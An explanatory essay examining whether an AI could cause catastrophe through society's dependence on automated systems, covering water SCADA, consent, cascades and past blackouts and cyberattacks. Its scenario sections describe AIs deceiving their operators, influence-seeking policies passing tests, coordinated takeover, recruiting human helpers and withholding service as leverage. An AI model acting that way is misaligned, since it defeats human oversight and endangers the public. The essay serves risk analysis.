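# Could an AI cause catastrophe without human consent because society depends on automated systems?

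## What is the claim, and what would count as consent?

Modern societies deliver power, water, payments, transport and food partly through automated systems, most of which are not AI. An automated system is equipment or software that carries out a task without a person approving each action. The claim is that an AI that gained control of enough of these systems could therefore cause a catastrophe without anyone agreeing to help it.

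Writers hold different versions of this view. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to take down civilisation "just by using the Internet". He argues that people would worry about such a population, so they should worry about the AIs. *Takeover Not Required* (2025) is a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI. It describes nearly the opposite situation, in which AIs don't need to seize anything because humans "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" and will probably miss any chance to take them back. Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), accepts that dependence on technology makes people increasingly vulnerable to AI, but thinks it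 unlikely that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans in every intellectual capacity, could end all human life.

One can accept that society depends on automated systems and still reject the worst conclusion. The two writers who accept most of the argument disagree about consent. In Karnofsky's comparison nobody has agreed to anything, whereas the MIRI essay describes people who gladly agreed years earlier. A waterworks is a useful example for clarifying this disagreement.

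### A water utility at three in the morning

The water authority of Albuquerque, New Mexico, has nearly 60 wells, nearly 50 pump stations and almost 70 reservoirs, according to *Optimizing Operations*, an article in the trade magazine WaterWorld. The authority manages these sites from a control centre using a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them. SCADA is one kind of industrial control system, a general term for computers that read sensors and operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.

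Small utilities have the same equipment. *New Control System and HMI Screens for a Municipal Ground Water Well* (Nasby, 2020) describes a new SCADA system for one well in Guelph, Ontario, that yields about 35 litres a second. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) identified 179 communities that had used one federal water fund between 2013 and 2023 to install SCADA, remote measurement, real-time control or automated metering. Of these, 45.8% had 10,000 people or fewer. The count leaves out communities that paid in some other way, so it doesn't show what share of communities nationally have these systems.

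The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes how such a system works. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a reservoir. A controller compares the reading with a set point, a target that an engineer entered beforehand. If the level is too low, the controller sends a command to an actuator, in this case the pump's motor. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. If the level drops too low at three in the morning, the pump starts without anyone approving that particular start.

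People are still involved, though. An operator can watch the level on a screen, change the set point or, in some setups, issue the command themselves. NIST says the rest is automated partly because humans may be unable to meet the timing that some processes need. It also treats human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations.

The same guide advises engineers to build systems that can step down in stages, from full automation to emergency operation with operators more involved, and then to fully manual operation. The manual fallback is the share of the service that people can still deliver at that last stage. A town with one well and a valve that a worker can turn by hand may keep most of its supply, while a utility with 50 pump stations and a small night shift will keep less. The smaller the fallback, the greater the dependence, which is the degree to which an essential need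 goes unmet when the automated system stops or misbehaves. Dependence is harder to measure across a whole country.

### Three meanings of consent

When the utility's managers bought the control system and its engineers chose the set points, they gave prior consent, meaning they agreed in advance that the system may act within some range. That consent lets the software start and stop pumps to keep a reservoir between two levels, but not empty the reservoir.

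MIRI's essay describes how competition keeps widening the consent people have already given. Suppose two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other just follows the AI. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the firm that does not check makes far more money, because it can place hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Nobody forces the careful firm to give up its checks, but it loses business until it does. Whether agreement still counts as consent when it is given under such pressure, or is hard to take back once given, is a separate dispute.

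Active cooperation is help that people give at the time of the harm, knowingly or unknowingly. For example, a technician who closes a valve has cooperated in the harm that follows, regardless of what they thought the valve was for.

Acquiescence is failing to stop a system that one could stop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, and in passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The passive kind comes close to acquiescence. *The System and the Singularity*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats passive loss of control as the more immediate danger, on the grounds that humans can cede control to automation long before any machine could take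 it by force. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

The word "could" matters in that definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a human reviewer needs for oversight to be real: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. An operator whose screen shows a full reservoir while the real one drains lacks usable evidence, and so has not acquiesced in the loss of water.

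Suppose a reservoir empties overnight and leaves a hospital without water. This could happen in several ways, and the consent involved would differ in each.

| How the reservoir empties | Prior consent | Active cooperation | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI breaks into the control server from outside, stops the pumps and sends false readings to the operator's screen | To the control system, but not to this use of it | None | None, since the operator sees nothing wrong |
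| The utility has let an AI choose any pumping schedule that saves electricity, and the AI lets the level run down | Yes | None | None, if nobody could have noticed in time |
| An AI with no access to the pumps emails a technician in a supervisor's name, and the technician shuts the valves | None | Yes, unknowingly | None |
| The level falls on the screen for an hour, and an operator who could start the pumps by hand trusts the software | To the control system | None | Yes |

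Only the break-in fits the phrase "without human consent" in every sense, and even there people had agreed to install the machinery that the AI used against them. The electricity-saving schedule is closer to the MIRI essay. No one needed to help that night because someone had given approval the year before.

A person who is deceived into helping, or paid to help while the purpose is hidden, cooperates without giving informed consent. The emailed technician did help, and without him the valves would have stayed open. But he agreed only to carry out a supervisor's routine instruction, and he would presumably have refused if he had known its purpose. Similarly, a contractor who takes an unknown client's money to replace a part in a pump controller has agreed only to the job and the fee.

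This matters because some of the most alarmed writers expect an AI to need that kind of help. According to a review in The Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first, and might have to manipulate them. The review also describes an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002. A person played a boxed-in AI and had two hours of online chat to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out, with nothing of value to offer. At least two gatekeepers did so, even though they knew in advance that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous. This shows that talk alone can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, but it doesn't show how often, and the persuader was human.

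If an AI caused a catastrophe by deceiving technicians into helping, nobody would have knowingly agreed to it, but people could still have prevented it by refusing to help. The claim that an AI needs no informed consent is therefore much weaker than the claim that it needs no active cooperation, and evidence of successful deception supports only the weaker claim.

### Automation and AI

Official usage can blur the distinction between these two. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partner agencies in several countries, has a category of "non-machine-learning-based AI" that includes ladder logic, the fixed rules that engineers write for industrial controllers. By that usage, the pump in the example is already an AI. It is more useful to distinguish software that follows rules someone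 wrote from software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most writers on AI risk mean the trained kind, particularly AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take a series of actions by themselves.

CISA and its partners also describe where trained models are used in an industrial site. Models near the sensors and controllers, and in the supervisory systems just above them, are mostly predictive. They spot early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance or recommend actions to an operator. Some modern controllers also run small models that balance loads or help to maintain a safe state. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most current agents, typically belong higher up, in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The guidance gives examples of "established and potential" uses, so it doesn't show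 what utilities have actually installed.

A society can depend heavily on automation but hardly at all on AI. A water utility with rule-based controllers would keep pumping if every AI model stopped. If the controllers stopped too, the taps would run dry once the reservoirs emptied, unless crews could work the pumps by hand. Harkness's examples in UnHerd are an air traffic control failure, a substation fire that shut Heathrow Airport and a blackout across Spain and Portugal. They are evidence of dependence on electricity and control systems, and she attributes none of them to AI.

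Each kind of dependence supports a different version of the claim. Karnofsky's version needs little more than dependence on automation, which gives an AI that breaks in something worth controlling. The MIRI essay's version needs dependence on AI itself, where people have already put a model in charge and would lose the service by removing it. The essay says AI is "not quite as entangled with our everyday lives as electricity and the internet", but predicts that it will be. Dependence on AI can also increase dependence on automation. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would weaken the manual fallback even if every hand valve stayed in place.

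### How bad is bad?

One empty reservoir is a local emergency. Wider harm arises in two main ways. In a common failure, many systems fail together because they share software, a supplier or a flaw, as when several hundred utilities install the same faulty controller update. In a cascade, a failure spreads because other systems relied on the part that failed. In NIST's example, the microwave communications network serving a power grid's SCADA system goes down, and without monitoring and control a large generating unit goes offline. A transmission substation then loses power, the imbalance spreads across the grid, and the resulting blackout can reach refineries, pipelines and water treatment plants. Common failures and cascades can occur together, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that simultaneous failures do not by themselves demonstrate a cascade.

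The results can differ enormously in size, and the argument is hard to assess unless they stay apart:

- Severe disruption is widespread loss of services with limited deaths and recovery within days or weeks.
- Catastrophe means deaths in the millions, or lasting harm of comparable size.
- Extinction means that no living humans remain.
- Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose, for good, the ability to change how their civilisation is run.

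Nothing on this list covers a blackout that killed fifty thousand people, which would be far worse than severe disruption but well short of catastrophe. "Loss of control" is not on the list either, because it describes a condition and not an amount of harm. Barrett and colleagues, using a method from safety engineering, separate hazards (dangerous states inside a system) from losses (what happens to people as a result). For example, a utility could lose control of its pumps for an hour without any customer noticing if its reservoirs were full.

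Evidence for one outcome does not carry over to the next, more severe one, because each requires something more to go wrong. A disruption becomes a catastrophe only if the failure outlasts stored water, tanker deliveries and repair efforts over a very large area. To cause extinction, it would also have to reach everyone who is left. People live far apart and rely on infrastructure to very different degrees. A family with a hand pump, for example, does not lose its water when a control server fails. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an event that killed billions would still not be extinction unless a further mechanism killed the survivors.

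They also put the point as simple probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be any of the permanent outcomes, among which they count an irreversible collapse of civilisation as well as extinction and disempowerment. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all of those outcomes once C has happened. Then

P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q).

To use invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome afterwards is 99%, the chance of a permanent outcome by this route is 0.1%. Even with excellent evidence about P(C), we would still need evidence about Q. The total must also include P(E without C), the chance of a permanent outcome with no catastrophe beforehand.

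That second term exists mainly because of permanent disempowerment, which could happen to healthy and prosperous people while infrastructure still worked. Institutions might hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until the bodies that could have reversed the arrangement no longer had any real influence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not amount to this, since people delegate all the time and keep the power to change their minds. Anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent has to explain why people would never regain that power, not just show that they would lack it for a long time.

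## How could an AI cause catastrophe if nobody agreed to help it?

The argument from dependence to catastrophe has four premises:

1. Essential services obey automated commands without a person approving each one.
2. An AI can issue, corrupt or withhold those commands.
3. The failure spreads faster than people can repair it.
4. The loss lasts long enough to kill people on a large scale.

All four have to hold for the same systems at the same time. For example, an AI's ability to access a railway's ticketing software doesn't support the argument that people would die because the water stays off.

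Society's dependence on automation mainly supports the premise that services obey automated commands. Albuquerque's water authority, for example, already runs its pump stations through SCADA, with no AI involved. Dependence also has some bearing on how many people would die, since a town with little manual fallback would run short of water sooner. But it is not evidence that an AI can reach the controls. Two towns can depend equally on their pump controllers even if only one has put them on a network that outsiders can enter. Estimating how fast failures would spread and how long services would be lost requires separate evidence about connections between services, spare parts, repair crews and stored supplies.

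"Issue, corrupt or withhold" covers three abilities. To issue a command to a pump, an AI needs an account or a network path that the controller accepts. To corrupt a command, or the sensor reading behind it, the AI needs a position between the sensor, the controller and the operator's screen. To withhold a command, the AI doesn't need to break in, but people must already have given it the job of sending that command.

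Repairs can fall further behind the damage as a disruption continues. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency crews, whose delayed repairs then keep the communications down for longer. A society can have the equipment and engineers it needs but be unable to get them to the right place. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) in which networks that rely on each other are more vulnerable than the same networks considered separately, but they warn that applying such a model to real infrastructure requires evidence about its actual connections and protections. Responses to a disruption can also reduce it instead of making it worse.

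### Why each step needs its own evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki propose what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. For outcomes that arrive by way of a catastrophe, they set out roughly this sequence:

hazardous process involving AI → real-world effects → large-scale spread → failure of intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failure of preservation or recovery → extinction or another permanent outcome

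Each step from one stage to the next needs its own argument, which has to name the barriers that would normally stop it and explain why they fail. For example, tight permissions may keep a badly behaved system from causing harm, or a company may find a dangerous capability in testing and never deploy the system. Stages can overlap, and some pathways skip a few. Counting barriers isn't enough, because two backups that look separate will both fail if they rely on the same communications link and that link goes down.

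The four premises cover this sequence only as far as catastrophe.

The logic of the steps can be written as a product. Suppose the automation premise is true, and let A mean that the AI reaches the controls, S that the failure outruns repair, and D that the loss lasts long enough to kill millions. The chance that a given route goes all the way is then

P(A) × P(S given A) × P(D given A and S).

If each of the three factors were one in two, the overall probability would be one in eight, and if each were one in ten, it would be one in a thousand. Sceptics can fairly point to how quickly it shrinks. But the factors are conditional probabilities, and an AI able to seize the controls of many utilities might also be able to interfere with repairs, so P(S given A) could be far higher than the record of ordinary accidents suggests. There are also several routes to catastrophe, and only one has to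 succeed.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical values for any of this. They suggest measuring parts of it on real systems, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they then stop it. Even if measured well, recovery from a local incident is weak evidence about recovery from a disaster that affects everyone.

### An AI misuses authority that people gave it

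Suppose a regional grid operator lets an AI decide which power stations run each hour and tells it to keep costs down. Its instructions give almost no weight to the risk of a rare blackout, so it leaves too little spare capacity, and one cold night the grid fails. The AI caused the blackout without breaking into anything or intending harm.

The operator had consented in advance to the AI making these decisions, but not to this result. Nobody actively cooperated, since nobody did anything that night to bring the grid down. Whether anyone acquiesced depends on whether the staff could see how thin the margin was and had time to overrule the schedule.

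In a more worrying version, an AI behaves well only while good behaviour serves its goals. In *What failure looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2019) explains how ordinary training might produce such an AI. Machine learning tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour doesn't solve the problem, since such a policy would also try to pass the tests.

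Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often because many different goals make influence useful, whereas the designers intended one specific goal. But training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to fake it. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

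In his account, these systems are useful for years, so people give them more to do. As armies and government offices automate, leaders come to rely on machinery they don't fully understand, and one day a commander might give an order and nothing would happen. Any attempt to respond could fail in the same way. This outcome is closer to permanent disempowerment than to mass death, and it doesn't require any service to fail.

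Limits on an AI's authority work only if they are enforced. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what a system is allowed to do from what it can cause. For example, a grid operator's rules might allow an AI only to recommend a schedule, but if its account can also send the schedule to the power stations, the rules alone don't stop it from doing so.

One grid operator's mistake affects one region. To cause a catastrophe this way, an AI would need similar authority in a great many places or a single role with enormous reach.

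### An AI takes control of systems that nobody gave it

As in the break-in at the waterworks, nobody consents in any sense to what the AI does if it hides well enough. This route is also the hardest for the AI. AI agents have already acted on outside computers without permission, but getting into a server is much easier than keeping control of a country's power grid while people try to take it back.

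Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay tries to show that the AIs could have the numbers for it, even if each one were no cleverer than a skilled person. He starts from an estimate that training the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

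The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for a year each. He estimates that this would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He adapts the figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, and treats the result as a bound rather than a forecast.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to other essays. He answers the objection that rival companies' AIs would restrain each other by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This reply relies on the assumption that the AIs all take the same side, and the comparison would look very different if half of them kept working for their owners. Carl Shulman, in the comments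 under Christiano's post, describes a mixed outcome in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army stay under human control.

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario also need property of their own that is safe from shutdown, because people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. They could deceive the company that runs them, so that its servers appear to be earning money while the AIs actually use them for their own purposes. They could also recruit human allies who rent servers and buy land in their own names. From this base, the AIs could build weapons, or get unwitting manufacturers to make robots with hidden back doors.

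Software can affect the physical world through people and machines, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It can pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to act for it, as some crime bosses have done from prison. It could also take over robots, which they think lack good software more than good hardware. Their early examples of AI affecting the physical world include a language model whose output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

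The parade is decent evidence that AI output can move people around a city by spreading a rumour, but it is no evidence that an AI could operate valves and breakers. The comparison with a remote worker is also limited, because a remote worker can only do what the site lets people do remotely. If a plant requires someone to turn a key in the control room, an AI needs a robot or a person there to turn it.

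The most extreme version of this account doesn't require society to depend on automated systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Their argument therefore supports the claim that an AI could cause catastrophe without human consent, but not the claim that it could do so because society depends on automated systems.

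An AI that wrecked the infrastructure might also destroy itself. AI Impacts notes that an AI would risk its own destruction if it killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain. The self-sufficient AI that Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* would need its own factories, mines and robots.

### Many copies of one AI fail together

A hundred utilities might each reasonably decide to buy the same AI. Suppose each utility's system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. If the failures were independent, all hundred systems would almost never fail on the same day, but if the entire risk came from one shared flaw, they would all fail together about once every three years. Widely used software has already failed in many places at once.

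In this case, the failure doesn't have to spread from one utility to the next, because all hundred already have the same fault. It can easily outpace repair crews, who can't be in a hundred places at once. But if the supplier can find the fault and send out a correction, all hundred utilities could recover together, provided the correction can still reach them.

Each utility consented in advance to its own system, but none agreed to the combined risk. Nobody may even have known what that risk was, because no buyer could see how many others had made the same choice. Nobody actively cooperated either. Anyone who knew about the flaw and could have halted the rollout but didn't would have acquiesced, but there may be no such person.

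Christiano's second scenario centres on this route. He imagines AI systems running so much of the economy and government that society eventually could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. Then there is a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems face conditions unlike anything in their training and go wrong. Their failures make conditions even stranger for the other systems, and more of them fail. Frightened people also make mistakes.

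People could see this danger coming and still do little about it, because the risk would be hard to measure and preparing for it could be expensive. If engineers were good at catching small failures early, there might never be a medium-sized failure that frightened people into acting.

Christiano's scenario combines two kinds of failure, one of which is much harder to repair. If a system fails because conditions are unfamiliar, an engineer who finds the fault can fix it. But a system that sought influence all along would resist the engineer, and it would have a reason to stop cooperating once society could no longer recover. Christiano thinks this second kind of failure distinguishes his scenario from an ordinary accident, because it would leave people with powerful systems they probably couldn't remove. Without influence-seeking, the scenario is a very bad cascade of failures, and whether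 it kills millions depends on how long services stay down, which he doesn't estimate.

Christiano is also vague about the ending, which he says probably includes "lots of obvious destruction". Shulman objected that readers would miss how violent it was. He argued that AIs in conflict with humanity would control military force that people couldn't overcome, and Christiano conceded that the phrase was an understatement. In the same exchange, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it.

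### An AI that people rely on stops working

An AI can also cause harm by doing nothing. Suppose hospitals, food distributors and electricity companies hand their scheduling to an AI service, let their old software lapse and stop training staff to do the work. If the service then goes down, the food distributors' trucks sit in depots because nobody left on staff knows how to plan the routes.

The customers had agreed to rely on the service, but not to lose it. The harm comes from the system stopping, so there is no harmful action for anyone to cooperate with. Acquiescence hardly applies either, because there is nothing left for anyone to halt. The closest thing to acquiescence came years earlier, when managers let the manual fallback disappear.

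An AI could cause catastrophe this way only if society depended on AI itself, not just on automation. The danger can grow even if AI doesn't improve, because people forget how to manage without it. Christiano doubts that unaided humans could withstand a mass failure of automation unless they had first made a large and costly effort to depend on it less.

An AI might deliberately stop working, or threaten to, and a company with no alternative would find it hard to refuse its demands. But most stoppages would presumably have more ordinary causes, such as a bankrupt supplier or a fire in a data centre. In those cases it is a stretch to say that the AI caused the catastrophe, because the harm came from depending on it, and any other indispensable service could have failed in the same way.

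### People who help without knowing it

An AI that can't control a system directly can get people to act for it. Karnofsky relies on this, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, but the methods they list involve different kinds of consent. Someone who joins the AIs in exchange for a promise of good treatment later has knowingly agreed to help, so a catastrophe that depended on that person would involve human consent. A blackmailed official knows what they are doing but has little choice. Only the people whom the AI tricks, or pays for work that looks innocent, help without knowing it, like the technician who shut the valves because of a fake email.

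An AI may find it easier to pay people than to trick them. People do jobs for strangers every day without asking what the jobs are for, and a large scheme can consist of small tasks that each look harmless. Karnofsky points out that a customer can usually rent servers without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and send the money itself. The obvious barriers are ordinary safeguards, such as identity checks on clients, work permits, and a second engineer who asks why a part is being replaced.

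The best recent evidence on how well an AI could persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, later revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, each person discussed a UK policy with either an AI or a human persuader, without learning which, and rated their own view on a 100-point scale before and after. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers.

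In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted people's views by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The debaters, and the canvassers in the third experiment, shifted views by about 6 points less than the AIs did. Coaching narrowed the debaters' gap to about 4 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AIs write as briefly and slowly as a human, which cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had given them false information.

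In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The AIs' effect on political views had shrunk from about 13 points to 2, typically ten months after the conversation, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This decline matters for elections, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that persuades a technician to close a valve, because the technician only has to do it once.

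The experiments were very different from the technician's situation. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, with at most £1 at stake. They knew which charity they were giving to, so the AI was not hiding what their help was for. The AI's advantage also came from making many claims in a conversation of 10 to 14 minutes, whereas a worker on a night shift might read three lines of an email and then phone the supervisor. The researchers also note that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade.

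Averages may be the wrong measure. Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI could fool only one technician in a thousand, and that each attempt were independent of the others. A thousand attempts would give it a 63% chance of fooling at least one, which might be enough for an attack that needs only one person in a laboratory. Shutting off the water in a hundred towns on the same night would take about 100,000 attempts, and at least one of the 99,900 technicians who refused would probably raise the alarm. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and small donations, neither of which shows how often workers who control dangerous equipment could be fooled.

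## What happened when widely used automated systems failed?

Past failures can test part of the argument from dependence, mainly the premises that a failure outpaces repair and that the loss lasts long enough to kill people on a large scale. Six of the eight failures described here were accidents, and two were attacks by people. No AI agent caused any of them, so they are evidence about automation and repair, but not about how easily an AI could gain access to the controls.

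### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003 the power went off across an area of eight US states and Ontario with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), part of the trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14 the company's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the software failed. A backup took over as designed, but it also took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

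The operators didn't know their alarms weren't working. When other companies called to report trouble on FirstEnergy's lines, they relied on outdated information and discounted the warnings. Meanwhile, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. The grid in northern Ohio collapsed soon after four o'clock, and the failure then spread across New York State in seconds.

The stalled alarm was only one cause. The task force also blames FirstEnergy for not understanding how weak its network was and for not trimming the trees, and it blames the regional bodies that should have helped diagnose the problem but lacked live data. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces the causes to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. In one respect FirstEnergy had too little automation, because it lacked an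 adequate system for automatically cutting off some customers when the voltage drops, which can save the rest of the grid.

New York's recovery from the 2003 blackout started in the west of the state, where part of the grid still had power. *Interim Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by NYISO, which runs the state's grid, describes how automatic protection split the network and left this section running. Dispatchers extended it into the dark areas, supplied power stations with the electricity they needed to restart, and reconnected customers in stages. They had a plan and had trained for this, and they finished in less than 30 hours. Ontario's grid was also back within 30 hours, according to IESO's *Blackout 2003*, but the province stayed in a state of emergency until 22 August while its power stations returned to full output. Some parts of the United States had no power for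 four days.

The blackout probably caused many more deaths than the three Fox News reported shortly afterwards. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) used data from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died in New York City without the blackout, allowing for the weather and the time of year. They found that accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, or about 90 extra deaths in total. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review article, repeats the causes they suspected, such as people climbing stairs because the lifts had stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

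The second blackout, on 28 April 2025, cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 pm. A panel of 49 experts found that the voltage in Spain rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Power plants have protective equipment that disconnects them automatically when the voltage leaves a safe range, which protects the plant but can make conditions worse for those still connected. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Automation was again only part of the explanation, as the panel blames a combination of factors, including electrical oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

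Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators began with stations that can start without it, a procedure called a black start. Power Peak Digest, another trade site, reports that some of the first attempts failed and some lines kept cutting out, but by 15:30 Spain had eight small grids running. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators, credits hydropower and the connections to France and Morocco for the recovery. Portugal's transmission network was fully back about 12 hours after the blackout began and Spain's after about 16 hours, though the last Spanish customers did not get power back until the following morning.

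Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, four of them from poisonous fumes or fires as people improvised light, heat or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that officials had missed. They trained three statistical models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, chose the one that best predicted early 2025, and used it to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 or over accounted for much of the increase. Portugal showed no clear increase.

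The Spanish figure is uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier estimate of 147 deaths over three days, with a range that included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou no longer found a clear excess when they looked at the whole week. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or that the extra days added too much noise to detect the effect.

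### An attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened the breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial control systems, traces the preparations to deceptive emails in May 2014.

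SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that staff unknowingly helped the attackers by enabling macros in Microsoft Office documents the attackers had sent them. A message in each document encouraged the reader to do this, which installed the malware. The attackers then stole passwords from the business network and used them to enter the control network through the companies' own remote connections. They operated the control software directly, much as an operator would, and the control system carried out their commands to open the breakers, so the malware didn't cause the blackout by itself.

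The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They wiped computers, permanently disabled some communication devices at substations, and in one case flooded a company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages. Even so, the power came back within three to six hours. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual operation, and closed the breakers by hand. The control systems took much longer to repair. NDTV, reporting on a US government investigation, said the affected sites were still running under constraints more than two months later.

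SANS and E-ISAC consider these companies attractive targets because their automation allowed someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. The limits of that automation also protected them, because crews could still operate the breakers by hand. SANS warns that utilities relying more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand.

### A market crash that lasted minutes

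On 6 May 2010, US stock indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell a further 5–6% in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Many of the almost 8,000 stocks and exchange-traded funds traded that day had similar swings.

A fund manager was using a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then began to sell them. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the high-frequency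 traders traded contracts back and forth among themselves because few longer-term investors were buying.

An automatic safeguard broke the loop when the exchange's system paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling for about another five minutes as the market rose, so it couldn't have caused the crash alone, but it was dangerous in a nervous market with few buyers. People at the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices.

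The market recovered quickly partly because its trading systems were undamaged. Nobody had to drive to a substation or rebuild a computer, and cancelling trades could undo at least some of the harm.

### Updates and cloud computing

In June 2017, attackers released NotPetya, malware that reached many of its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Customers had agreed to receive updates, but not one containing malware. NotPetya then copied itself across company networks and scrambled the data on each machine beyond practical recovery. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

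The shipping company Maersk was one of the largest victims. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He said the company handled about 80% of its normal volume manually during that time. That is an unusually high share for a company with almost no working computers, though Snabe had an interest in presenting the recovery well.

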